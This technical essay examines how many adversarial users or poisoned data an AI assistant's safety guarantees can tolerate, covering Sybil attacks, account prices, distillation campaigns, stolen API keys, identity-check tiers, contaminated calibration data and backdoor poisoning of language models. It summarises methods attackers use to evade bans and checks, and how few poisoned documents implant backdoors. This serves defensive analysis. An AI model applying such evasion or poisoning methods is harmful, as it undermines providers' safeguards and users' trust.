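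Some computer networks give the same task to several members so that one dishonest member cannot spoil the result. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, pointed out that this protection fails if one participant joins under many names, and called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack. Where new identities are free, one person can make up any fraction of the membership. If a service has a million honest accounts, someone who opens another million holds half of the total.

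Douceur asked whether members could stop one participant from posing as many without a trusted authority to check identities. They could make each newcomer prove that they have some scarce resource, for example by solving a puzzle that takes a computer a certain amount of work. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so a participant with 1,000 times that member's resources can pass as 1,000 members. Unless everyone takes the test at the same time, even a weak participant can reuse the same computer to pass it repeatedly under new names.

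A public AI assistant has the same problem. If the company admits customers who can afford only $1, someone with $30,000 can pose as 30,000 customers.

Douceur concluded that large networks need an authority that vouches for identities, and warned that some systems depend on one without acknowledging it. For example, a company that verifies accounts by text message relies on phone companies to make numbers scarce. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, sellers with thousands of SIM cards pass these checks for anyone who pays, and can use one card on hundreds of platforms.

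### What an attacker's budget can buy

Suppose honest customers hold N accounts, each account costs an attacker c, and all attackers together have a budget B. They can open at most B/c accounts, so

adversarial fraction of accounts ≤ (B/c)/(N + B/c) = B/(B + cN).

The table applies this to a budget of $30,000 and a million honest accounts. Three of the prices are the Cambridge researchers' averages for passing a text-message check in the year to July 2025. These averages cover many kinds of online platform, so an AI company's checks may cost more to pass.

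| Cost per account (c) | Accounts that $30,000 buys | Largest adversarial fraction of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (text-message check, UK) | 300,000 | 23% |
| $0.26 (text-message check, US) | 115,000 | 10% |
| $1 | 30,000 | 2.9% |
| $4.93 (text-message check, Japan) | 6,100 | 0.6% |
| $100 | 300 | 0.03% |

Unlike the estimates in the last two sections, this bound does not require the company to recognise any attacker, but it depends on correct figures for the attackers' budget and the price of an account.

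The budget B has to be the total for all attackers. If 100 people each have $30,000, then B is $3 million, and at $100 per account the limit is back at 2.9%. The budget also needs a time period. Attackers who spend $30,000 every month and never lose an account will hold 3,000 accounts after ten months. If the company bans adversarial accounts after a week on average, the same spending maintains only about 70 accounts at a time.

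A fixed budget is a poor model of attackers who make money from their accounts, since they can reinvest what they earn. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes proxy services that resell access to Anthropic's models for as little as a tenth of the official price. Some sellers make money just by opening an account. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an investigation by the identity-software company Okta, describes a service called Poison Claude that hoarded $100 credits from Amazon's cloud business and resold the access. A mistake by its operators revealed nearly 900 active users. If an account costs $1 to open and comes with $100 of credit that the attacker can sell, c is negative and the bound no longer limits the adversarial fraction.

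The bound is also on the adversarial fraction of accounts, whereas a guarantee about each request depends on the adversarial fraction of requests. The company therefore has to cap how many requests each account can send. With the earlier values of r = 0.00001, s = 1 and a target of δ = 0.0001, the guarantee holds with up to about 9 adversarial requests in 100,000. If no adversarial account can send more requests than the average benign one, an account must cost about $333. If an adversarial account can send ten times as many as the average benign one, an account must cost about $3,330.

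A $100 account fee would limit attackers with $30,000 to 300 accounts, which keeps the adversarial fraction ε to about 0.03% on a service with a million honest customers. But the fee would cost those customers $100 million in total and drive some of them away. If only a tenth stayed, the limit on ε would rise to about 0.3%. A better check is easy for an honest person to pass once but hard for an attacker to pass again for each extra account. A passport check comes close, because most honest users who have a passport need to show it only once, while an attacker who wants 300 accounts needs 300 people's documents.

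### Agreement protocols and blockchains

Guarantees for other systems already depend on a limited share of bad participants. In Byzantine agreement, a group of computers must reach one decision even though some may lie. In the early 1980s, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that if messages carry no signatures, this is possible only when fewer than a third of the members are faulty. In a group of three, for example, one liar can prevent agreement. Suppose A tells B to pay a bill, and C tells B that A said not to. B cannot tell whether A sent two different orders or C misreported one.

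Systems usually enforce that limit with a closed membership list. An administrator decides which computers belong, so nobody can add more under new names. Douceur calculated that, without this protection, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty participants if each faulty participant can present g identities. With φ = 1/3 and g = 10, that is 3.3%. His formula is an approximation for small φ, and including the extra identities in the total gives 4.8%.

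Blockchains have open membership, so they tie influence to resources that cost money. In Bitcoin, computers compete to solve puzzles much like the ones Douceur described, and each participant's chance of adding the next block of transactions is proportional to their computing power. An attacker gains nothing by splitting one computer among 1,000 names. The contest also never stops, so the attacker cannot finish a puzzle under one name and then reuse the computer under another. The usual security argument relies on honest participants controlling more than half the computing power, and an attacker would have to spend heavily on hardware and electricity to change that. Other blockchains weight participants by the money they have deposited, and are typically secure only if attackers hold less than a third of the total deposits.

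An AI company can limit the adversarial fraction of requests by charging for each one. If benign users spend $1 million a month on requests, attackers who spend $30,000 at the same price can send at most 2.9% of the total, however many accounts they use. A per-request guarantee depends on this fraction.

In an agreement protocol, liars below the threshold cannot change the decision, but an AI assistant answers each request separately, so even one attacker can cause a failure.

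### Compromised phones in federated learning

In federated learning, each phone uses its owner's data to compute an update to a shared model, then sends a server the update but not the data. The server averages the updates from many phones. An attacker who controls some of the phones can send harmful updates. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, found that earlier research on attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy had commonly assumed that 20% to 50% of participants were compromised. For Google's keyboard app, which has about a billion installations, 25% would be about 250 million compromised phones.

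Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that realistic shares of attackers are far smaller. They put the limit at 0.1% for attackers who only tamper with the data on a phone, and at 0.01% for attackers who break into the phone and write the update themselves. Attackers have to buy phones at about $25 each or take over other people's, and then evade malware scanners and Android's checks for tampered devices. A team skilled enough to do this could make money more directly through bank fraud.

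The argument is convincing for very large systems, but the percentages do not apply to small ones. At $25 a phone, buying 0.01% of a billion phones costs $2.5 million, but buying 0.01% of a million phones costs $2,500. Shejwalkar and colleagues took their ranges from surveys and discussions with experts, not from a count of compromised phones. They also assume the provider has already dealt with Sybil attacks, and doing so is the hardest part for a chat assistant that anyone can open in a web browser.

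Even a small fraction of compromised phones can matter. When the server simply averaged the updates, harmful ones from 0.01% of phones cut accuracy on a handwriting test from 83.4% to 73.4%. Simple defences, such as a cap on the size of each update, kept the loss below one percentage point in most settings, even with 1% of phones compromised. Like a cap on requests, a cap on update size limits how much each participant can do, and it can be used alongside limits on how many participants there are.

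### The distillation campaigns

Developers often distil their own models by training a weaker one on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this covertly with Claude by collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The number of adversaries is therefore three if we count organisations, but about 24,000 if we count accounts.

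Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services that spread traffic over large numbers of accounts. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Such an account is neither wholly benign nor wholly adversarial, so its owner's status is weak evidence about any one request. Many of the prompts looked harmless individually, and Anthropic recognised the campaigns because similar prompts recurred across coordinated accounts.

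Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes later campaigns to seven Chinese companies, including the original three. Alibaba's was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. The table compares how heavily three of the companies used their accounts.

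| Company | Period | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

If Anthropic had capped each account at 50 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed 60,000 accounts to sustain its peak request rate, but the cap would hardly have affected the other two at their average rates. At the American price of a text-message check, 60,000 accounts cost under $16,000. At $100 each they cost $6 million, which a company of Alibaba's size could still afford, so a bound based on a $30,000 budget does not apply to attackers like these.

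Moonshot's traffic also shows how hard it can be to say which requests are adversarial. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded questions from its own customers, who thought its Kimi model was answering them, and kept at least some of the replies for training. Mostly ordinary users wrote these questions, so the text may be indistinguishable from benign use. Such requests probably violate a guarantee against data leaks about as often as benign ones do, but every answer that Moonshot kept violates a guarantee against copying the model.

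Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of those accounts together. This makes a ban more expensive for the attacker, who loses many accounts at once. In the February case, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns, which made them easier to link. An attacker can avoid such links by paying for separate cards and network connections, but this also raises c.

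### When the verified user is someone else

A stolen account lets an attacker avoid the cost of opening one. Programs usually connect to an AI model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to charge for their requests. Anthropic's September report describes a French-speaking activist who spent a month attacking political parties, media and other organisations in Europe using only stolen keys. The activist's software rotated among the keys so that the attacks blended in with the key owners' normal traffic. In another case, people suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

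In these cases, an identity check on the account holder would have found a real customer with a legitimate reason to use the model. Anthropic notes that stolen keys help attackers hide, as well as giving them free computing power, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

Let h be the share of honest accounts that attackers can also use. The bound becomes

share of accounts under attackers' control ≤ (B/c + hN)/(B/c + N).

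Suppose B is $30,000, c is $100, N is a million and h is 0.1%. Attackers then control up to 1,300 accounts, or 0.13%, only 300 of which they opened. Raising c to $1,000 would reduce the share only to about 0.10%. At that point, the company would gain more from protecting its customers' accounts than from making new ones harder to open.

Nobody has published a good estimate of h for an AI service. Kirk reports that a collection of stolen data from 5,871 infected computers, released on Telegram in August 2026, contained thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys. A session token keeps a user signed in, so a thief who copies it can skip the password and any second login step. Okta sells products that protect against this kind of theft, so it has an interest in stressing it, but the cases Anthropic describes are similar.

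Attackers can also get a real person to pass an identity check for them. One group described in Anthropic's report sent victims to imitation verification sites for other online services. The victims completed the genuine check, and the attackers captured the verified session and the documents. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* reports that each new control on access to American models, including live face checks, has led to a trade in ways to evade it. Such checks make accounts more expensive, but attackers can still buy them.

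### Identity checks and access tiers in 2026

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), a spokesperson said the requirement applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that individuals need a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

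Selective checks raise the average cost of an account by less than a universal check would. If opening an account costs $1, getting past an ID check costs $100 and the company checks one adversarial account in ten, an attacker who pays whenever asked spends about $11 per account. An attacker who abandons the checked accounts spends about $1.11 per surviving account. A bound on the adversarial fraction should use the smaller figure, because attackers can choose the cheaper strategy.

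A universal check that reliably limited each person to one account would do more. In the earlier example, where 1,000 people in a million are adversarial and each of them holds 20 accounts, it would cut the adversarial fraction of accounts from about 2% to 0.1%. The check alone could not lower the fraction further, because an adversarial person with a valid passport would also pass.

Anthropic and OpenAI ask for more than identity before they relax safeguards on cybersecurity work. A request to exploit a software flaw may come from a criminal or from someone hired to test the system. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk depends on the model, the user, and how much of the use the company can see.

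Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

- **Defense Access** is for defensive work such as analysing malware. Individuals and organisations can apply, and there is no default limit on the number of users.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks on computer systems. It covers up to 75 users and requires evidence such as professional certifications or past test reports.
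- **Specialized Access** is for testing critical systems such as power grids. It covers up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Some rules address stolen credentials directly. In Anthropic's developer console, the two higher tiers do not allow API keys. Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, so a thief could not have used one for three weeks, and from December 15, 2026 it will not allow any. Since October 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individuals in its equivalent programme, Daybreak, to register a physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone does not qualify. A physical key makes a login much harder to steal, but it may not help once a thief has copied the token of an open session.

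Evidence of professional work can also be misleading. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies they had broken into and extorted. People who earn such rewards can apply for Defense Access. A verified name would have made this attacker easier to trace and made it harder for them to return after a ban, but it would not have revealed what they were doing.

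### A separate guarantee for each tier

Access tiers change the safeguards as well as ε, so a guarantee has to specify both the tier and the model. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2, which vetted organisations can use, and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Their safeguards and users differ.

Suppose 99% of requests come from an open tier where ε is 0.001 and 1% of attacks get past a filter. The other 1% of requests come from a verified tier with no filter, where ε is 0.0001 but every attack succeeds. The failure event is useful help with a cyberattack, which benign users never cause. The failure probability is then at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 in the open tier and 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001 in the verified tier. Weighting the tiers by their traffic gives about 0.000011 overall.

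A single guarantee for all users would combine the ε for all traffic, about 0.00099, with the success rate of the worst input in any tier. Because that input always succeeds, the bound would also be about 0.00099, 90 times higher than the tiered bound. It would be valid but needlessly pessimistic, because it assumes that attackers in the open tier face the verified tier's weaker safeguards.

Separate guarantees also show where the risk is concentrated. In this example, a verified user's request is ten times as likely to produce a harmful answer as an open user's, even though attackers are ten times rarer in the verified tier. If vetting worked less well than the company believed and ε in the verified tier were 0.01, the overall figure would rise about tenfold, to 0.00011, even though that tier has only 1% of the traffic.

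The verified tier offers attackers more, so an adversarial fraction measured in its first months may rise later. Anthropic's September report says that some groups are trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to gain access to an unreleased Claude model.

A fraction is an awkward way to state the limit for a small tier. One thief in a 25-person team is 4% of its users, and a second makes it 8%. A company would do better to state how many compromised users the tier can tolerate and how much each could do before someone noticed. It can also investigate 25 people far more thoroughly than a million.

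Separate guarantees are therefore sounder than one for everybody, provided that users in one tier cannot give their access to users in another. OpenAI prohibits customers in its programme from reselling access or sharing it with outsiders, and Anthropic requires separate approval for any service that uses the relaxed safeguards on behalf of clients. If an approved firm let the public send requests through its account, attackers from the open tier could use the verified tier, where the open tier's filter does not apply.

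### What the checks cost benign users

People without the right documents lose access first. Anthropic does not accept digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper documents. OpenAI's Daybreak is unavailable in some regions and to people under 18, and individuals need a paid plan and a security key. Small security firms find the requirements harder to meet than large ones do. A testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that such programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools.

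Checks also fail through no fault of the user. OpenAI removed access for some individual Daybreak accounts because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and asked the affected users to apply again, without promising to approve them.

Lacking an identity check can also disrupt service for legitimate users. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on July 1. To keep serving some users, a company would have needed to collect nationality information from everyone beforehand.

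Identity checks reduce privacy even when they work. An outside firm, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies that Anthropic collects. Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal, and may have to disclose them in response to a legal demand. It says it does not train models on them. Its cyber programme also generally requires customers to let it retain their data for safety monitoring, although some organisations are exempt. Someone who asks an assistant about an illness or a political protest may reasonably be less frank if the account is tied to a passport.

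Anthropic and OpenAI limit these costs by reserving their strictest checks for the tools that could do the most damage. Most people, including attackers, can still open an ordinary account cheaply, so a guarantee for those accounts has to rely more on safeguards than on a low adversarial fraction.

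## When safety evidence comes from the same mixed population

Adversarial users can attack the assistant, and they also supply part of the evidence behind its guarantee, which they want to be wrong. The company counts failures in its logs, collects ratings from all users, uses past conversations to set thresholds, and may train the next version of the assistant on those conversations.

### Bounds on the benign failure rate

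The bound (1 − ε)r + εs depends on the benign failure rate r, which the company measured on clean requests before launch. Its live logs are larger and closer to what customers really send, but they give only R, the failure rate over all requests. If adversarial requests fail at rate q, then

R = (1 − ε)r + εq, so r = (R − εq)/(1 − ε).

The logs do not show q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If attackers caused none of the failures, r is R/(1 − ε). If every adversarial request caused a failure, r is (R − ε)/(1 − ε). Therefore

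(R − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ r ≤ R/(1 − ε),

with zero as the lower limit when the left-hand side is negative.

Suppose 0.5% of requests fail and 1% are adversarial. Then r is at most 0.005/0.99, or 0.505%. It could be as low as zero, because attackers would account for every failure if half of their requests succeeded. The table keeps R at 0.5% and varies ε.

| Adversarial fraction of requests (ε) | Lowest possible r | Highest possible r | Failure bound if attackers change their methods (R + ε) |
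|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.40% | 0.501% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 0.503% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.505% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.556% | 10.5% |

The upper limit on r hardly depends on ε, so a rough limit on ε is enough to show that the assistant works well for benign users. Once ε reaches R, the lower limit is zero, and the company can't tell from the failure rate whether accidents or attacks are causing its failures. It therefore can't use the rate to decide whether to improve the assistant's accuracy or block more attackers.

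The logs already contain attacks, so R is a fair estimate of the failure probability as long as attackers keep behaving as they did. If none of the logged attacks succeeded but all later ones did, the failure probability would rise from R to R + ε.

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, prove that the limits on r are tight, meaning that a narrower range would require further information. They also cover contamination that depends on the benign data. If a malicious browser extension overwrites exactly the customer requests on which the assistant would have failed, those benign failures are missing from the logs. The range for r then widens to between R − ε and R + ε. In the example, the true benign failure rate could be 1.5%, three times the rate in the logs.

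Both ranges require an upper limit on ε that comes from outside the data. Horowitz and Manski argue that robust statistics always assumes such a limit, even if only implicitly. They prefer a range to a single estimate, and the ten readings from the first section show why a range can be informative. Before the analyst sees the readings, one clerical error could move their mean by any amount. Once the analyst sees nine readings between 8 and 11 and one of 112, and knows that at most one is wrong, the mean of the correct readings must be between 9.8 and 21.3.

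If the company counts customers' complaints instead of checking its logs, attackers can file false complaints or not report real leaks. The limits on r still hold if benign users report accurately, because they allow for any reported failure rate among attackers. The bound R + ε also holds. But R alone no longer estimates the failure probability, because it omits the leaks that attackers did not report.

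### Thresholds set on contaminated data

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability, called the coverage. Suppose the assistant sorts each message into one of five topics and asks for a password if the set of likely topics includes account data. The company takes 999 past messages with known topics as calibration data. It gives each message a score, which is high if the model gave the correct topic a low probability. For 95% coverage, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. For a new message, the set includes every topic that scores no higher than the threshold.

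If the new message comes from the same population as the 999 old ones, the score of its correct topic is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950.

That probability is an average over the mixed population. If 1% of messages are adversarial and the set omits the correct topic for all of them, coverage is still 95% as long as the error rate for benign messages is 4/99, or about 4%. Every attacker who asked for account data would then avoid the password check. The same can happen for any ε up to 5%, though at 5% benign messages could have no errors.

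A company may want to promise 95% coverage to benign users specifically. If the error rate over the mixture is at most α, the rate for benign users is at most α/(1 − ε), by the same algebra as before. The company can aim for an error rate of α(1 − ε) over the mixture, which is 4.95% in the example. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) credits this correction to Barber and colleagues. The correction lowers the target error rate only slightly when ε is small, and it works for any adversarial distribution, but the resulting 95% guarantee covers only benign users.

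*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies the uncorrected method when the calibration data follow Huber's mixture. It proves that coverage for clean cases falls short of the target by at most ε times the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the clean and contaminating scores, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Because this distance is never more than 1, benign coverage is at least 94% with a 95% target and ε = 1%. The simpler algebra guarantees 94.95%, so the paper's bound is better only if the company knows that the distance is below about 0.05, and attackers have no reason to keep their scores that close to benign ones.

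Contamination can also push coverage above the target. High scores in the calibration data raise the threshold and enlarge the sets, so the assistant would ask more customers for passwords they don't need to give. Low scores reduce the threshold and can leave benign users with coverage below the target.

In one set of experiments, Clarkson and colleagues replaced 20% of the labels with random ones and aimed for 90% coverage. The standard method covered 95% to 99% of clean test cases, and its sets averaged 2.7 to 3.5 of the five possible labels. Their correction, which estimates the excess coverage and lowers the threshold to match, covered about 92% of clean cases with an average of 1.5 to 3.1 labels per set.

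That correction requires a known noise level, which the researchers admit is not very realistic, and errors that depend only on the true label. Careless reviewers' errors might meet these conditions, but attackers can choose which messages to mislabel. If the company lowered its threshold on the assumption that the errors were random, attackers could push benign coverage below the target.

### When false reports make predictions useless

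When the prediction is a number, conformal prediction gives an interval instead of a set. Suppose the assistant predicts delivery times, and the company calibrates the intervals on times that 999 customers report. The threshold is again the 950th smallest error. If 49 customers falsely report extremely late deliveries, the other 950 errors are genuine and the threshold is the largest of them. With 50 such reports, the threshold is one of the false errors. The coverage guarantee would still hold, but the intervals could extend 30 years into the future, which is too wide to be useful.

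According to Zhang and colleagues, in a large sample, an adversary who controls a share ε of the calibration data can move the threshold only between the clean scores' quantiles at levels (1 − α − ε)/(1 − ε) and (1 − α)/(1 − ε). With α = 5% and ε = 1%, these are roughly the 95th and 96th percentiles. With ε = 4%, the upper limit rises to roughly the 99th. When ε reaches α, the upper level reaches 100% and the adversary can make the interval arbitrarily long. A company that wants a lower error rate must therefore keep more attackers out of its calibration data.

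The effect on interval length also depends on how spread out the clean scores are near the threshold. If few deliveries have errors near that size, moving the threshold by one percentile can lengthen the interval a lot. False reports in the training data also shift the predictions themselves. Collecting more data reduces sampling error but removes neither effect if the adversarial share stays the same.

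### Averages when some accounts lie

For ratings, the company also knows which ones came from the same account. Suppose honest ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and each account rates 100 answers. A single rating one point below the average is unremarkable. But if all customers have similar standards, the averages of honest accounts have a standard deviation of only 0.1, so an account whose average is one point too low stands out.

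Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches*, measure how much this helps. In their model, N users each supply a batch of n data points with d measurements per point. A share ε of the users are adversarial, see everyone's data and coordinate their replies. Each benign user's own mean may differ from the overall mean by up to b. If each measurement has a standard deviation of at most 1 and the measurements are uncorrelated, the error of their estimate is at most a constant times

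√(ε/n) + √(d/(nN)) + b.

The first term comes from the adversarial users, the second from sampling, and the third from real differences between benign users. With ε = 1% and n = 100, the first term is 0.01. It would be √ε = 0.1 for a method that ignored which ratings came from the same account. Adding users reduces only the sampling term, while adding ratings per user reduces the first term as well.

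The result requires ε to be below 10%, but the method does not need its exact value, because it can search over possible values with modestly more data and computing time. The relevant ε is a share of accounts, since an attacker with 20 accounts supplies 20 batches.

This approach works better for ratings than for rare failures. If the assistant fails on 0.00001 of benign requests, a single request's outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.003. With the same ε and n, even if we ignore the constant, the attackers' contribution to the error is about 0.00003, three times the rate the company wants to measure.

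Attackers may also supply most of the data, for example in a campaign to rate a new version down. No method can then reliably find the benign mean from the data alone, as the first section explained. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, show that an analyst can still produce a short list of estimates, at least one of which is accurate. This works because false data can shift an estimate far only if they differ greatly from the genuine data, and then they form a separate cluster. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best estimate on the list has an error of about σ/√g, where g is the share of the data that is genuine and σ is the standard deviation of the genuine data.

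Suppose the accounts' average ratings fall into three equal clusters, around 1, 3.8 and 5. The company can't tell from the ratings which cluster is honest, but a few customers it has interviewed could be enough to identify it. According to Charikar and colleagues, the number of verified data points needed to choose from a list grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The verified customers must be typical of benign users.

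### Learning from helpers and trolls

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2022) studies how to train a chatbot on public feedback without learning from people who are trying to corrupt it. Its test, SafetyMix, trains a small model to recognise unsafe messages, using 200 examples that simulated users supply and label, about ten each. Half the users are helpers, who label correctly, and the rest are trolls. The standard kind of troll gives the wrong label 80% of the time.

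To find the trolls, the researchers trained models on part of the data and compared their predictions with the users' labels on the rest. They could then remove individual messages where the two disagreed, or every message from a user with too many disagreements. The table gives the final model's error rate on clean test data.

| Data removed before training | Helpers only | Half trolls who flip labels | Half trolls who label hard-to-spot unsafe messages as safe |
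|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| All troll data, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Judging users as well as messages worked best against trolls who flipped labels, for the same reason that batches help with ratings. It backfired against trolls who sent only subtly unsafe messages and called them safe. The training data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind for the models to learn from. Only 29% of the messages that the message-level filter removed in this case came from trolls, and the rest came from helpers.

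Most services are likely to have a far smaller share of trolls than half, and 200 examples is a tiny training set. Ju and colleagues also used real conversations with Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3, where paid reviewers rated 31% of people's messages as poor quality. The reviewers considered 42% of those rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all messages. Like the toxicity scores in public chat logs, that figure is not an adversarial fraction. Considering a user's other messages again made bad ones easier to identify.

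In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained BlenderBot 3x, the next version of the chatbot, on such conversations and feedback from users who had agreed to take part. They used techniques for ignoring users who tried to trick the model. People preferred BlenderBot 3x to BlenderBot 3, and it gave safer replies in difficult situations. The experiment shows that a developer can gain from mixed data, but it doesn't bound what a determined attacker could have taught the model.

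### Poisoning by number or by share

An attacker can poison a model by planting examples in its training data that make it misbehave. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger. Earlier studies usually described the attacker's power as the percentage of the training data that was poisoned, much like ε.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents was a better measure than their percentage for the backdoors they studied. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, at a standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, and some of the smaller ones received half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents,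 which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but the researchers saw no success with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

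A limit on ε that is safe for one model can therefore be unsafe for another. Suppose a developer promises that its training is safe if at most 0.001% of the tokens are poisoned. For the 600-million-parameter model, this limit allows about 70 documents of average length, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it allows about 1,500, six times as many as the attack needed.

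The likely reason is that clean data contain no examples of the trigger, so every training input with the trigger is poisoned, however much clean text surrounds them. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, supports the emphasis on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. In 161 fine-tuning runs, it found no successful backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. The required number varies with the model, the training and the behaviour, so 250 is not a general threshold.

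*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a partial explanation from a simple mathematical model. If a network can learn new features from its data, the trigger strength an attacker needs grows with the fourth root of the dilution. Reducing the poisoned share 10,000-fold then requires a trigger 10 times as strong, compared with 100 times for a network with fixed features.

The share of poisoned data seems to matter more when clean and poisoned data give different answers to the same question. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often a model preferred the answer that planted comments favoured. For its smallest model, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised this preference by 3 percentage points, and poisoning 0.1% raised it by 19. Larger models shifted by similar amounts at the same share, but later fine-tuning removed more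 of the effect.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studied general damage instead of a targeted change. It measured how much worse a model predicted clean text after training on a mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ of clean text P and poisoned text Q, and found that the damage grew approximately as a power of ε. Clean text competes directly with the poison in this setting, so adding more clean text reduces the damage. A developer could reasonably cap the poisoned share of the data to limit this kind of damage, and cap the number of poisoned documents to limit backdoors.

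If benign users never send the trigger, a backdoor can also raise one failure rate in a mixed guarantee, s, to 1 without changing the other, r, and ordinary tests will show nothing wrong. A company that assumes s = 1 has already allowed for this, but one that uses a lower success rate measured on a named class of attacks has not, because its tests would not include a trigger that only the attacker knows.

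Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours and did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poisoning can survive such training, more so in larger models. They found some effect even when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned.

### Certificates that count altered examples

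Some defences guarantee that a model's output will not change if an attacker alters up to k training examples. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) does this by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and letting the models vote. One altered example affects only one part, so in the worst case it moves one vote from the winner to a rival. If the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, k altered examples cannot change the result.

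They applied the method to an agent that chooses software tools. With 50,000 training examples split into 500 parts, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose a particular wrong tool on the median test prompt. The 500 models, one per part, all started from the same pretrained model, so the certificate does not cover poisoned data used to train that model.

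The number of altered examples a certificate can cover depends on the number of parts. If the developer had 5 million examples and still used 500 parts, the certificate could cover at most about 250 altered examples, or 0.005% of the data. More parts would raise the limit but require more computation. A response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when 500 models ran one after another on a single processor. Ghitu and Wicker used only 20 parts for data about which replies people prefer, and tested certificates for at most nine altered examples.

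A company that trains on its users' conversations therefore has to convert ε into a count of adversarial conversations. If 0.01% of conversations are adversarial, a training set of one million contains about 100 of them and a set of ten million contains about 1,000. A certificate for 249 altered examples would cover the smaller set but not the larger one, although ε is the same for both.

The company can also limit how many examples it accepts from each account. Without a limit, one attacker could supply 250 poisoned conversations from a single account. If the company accepts only one conversation per account and each account costs $100, the same attack costs $25,000.
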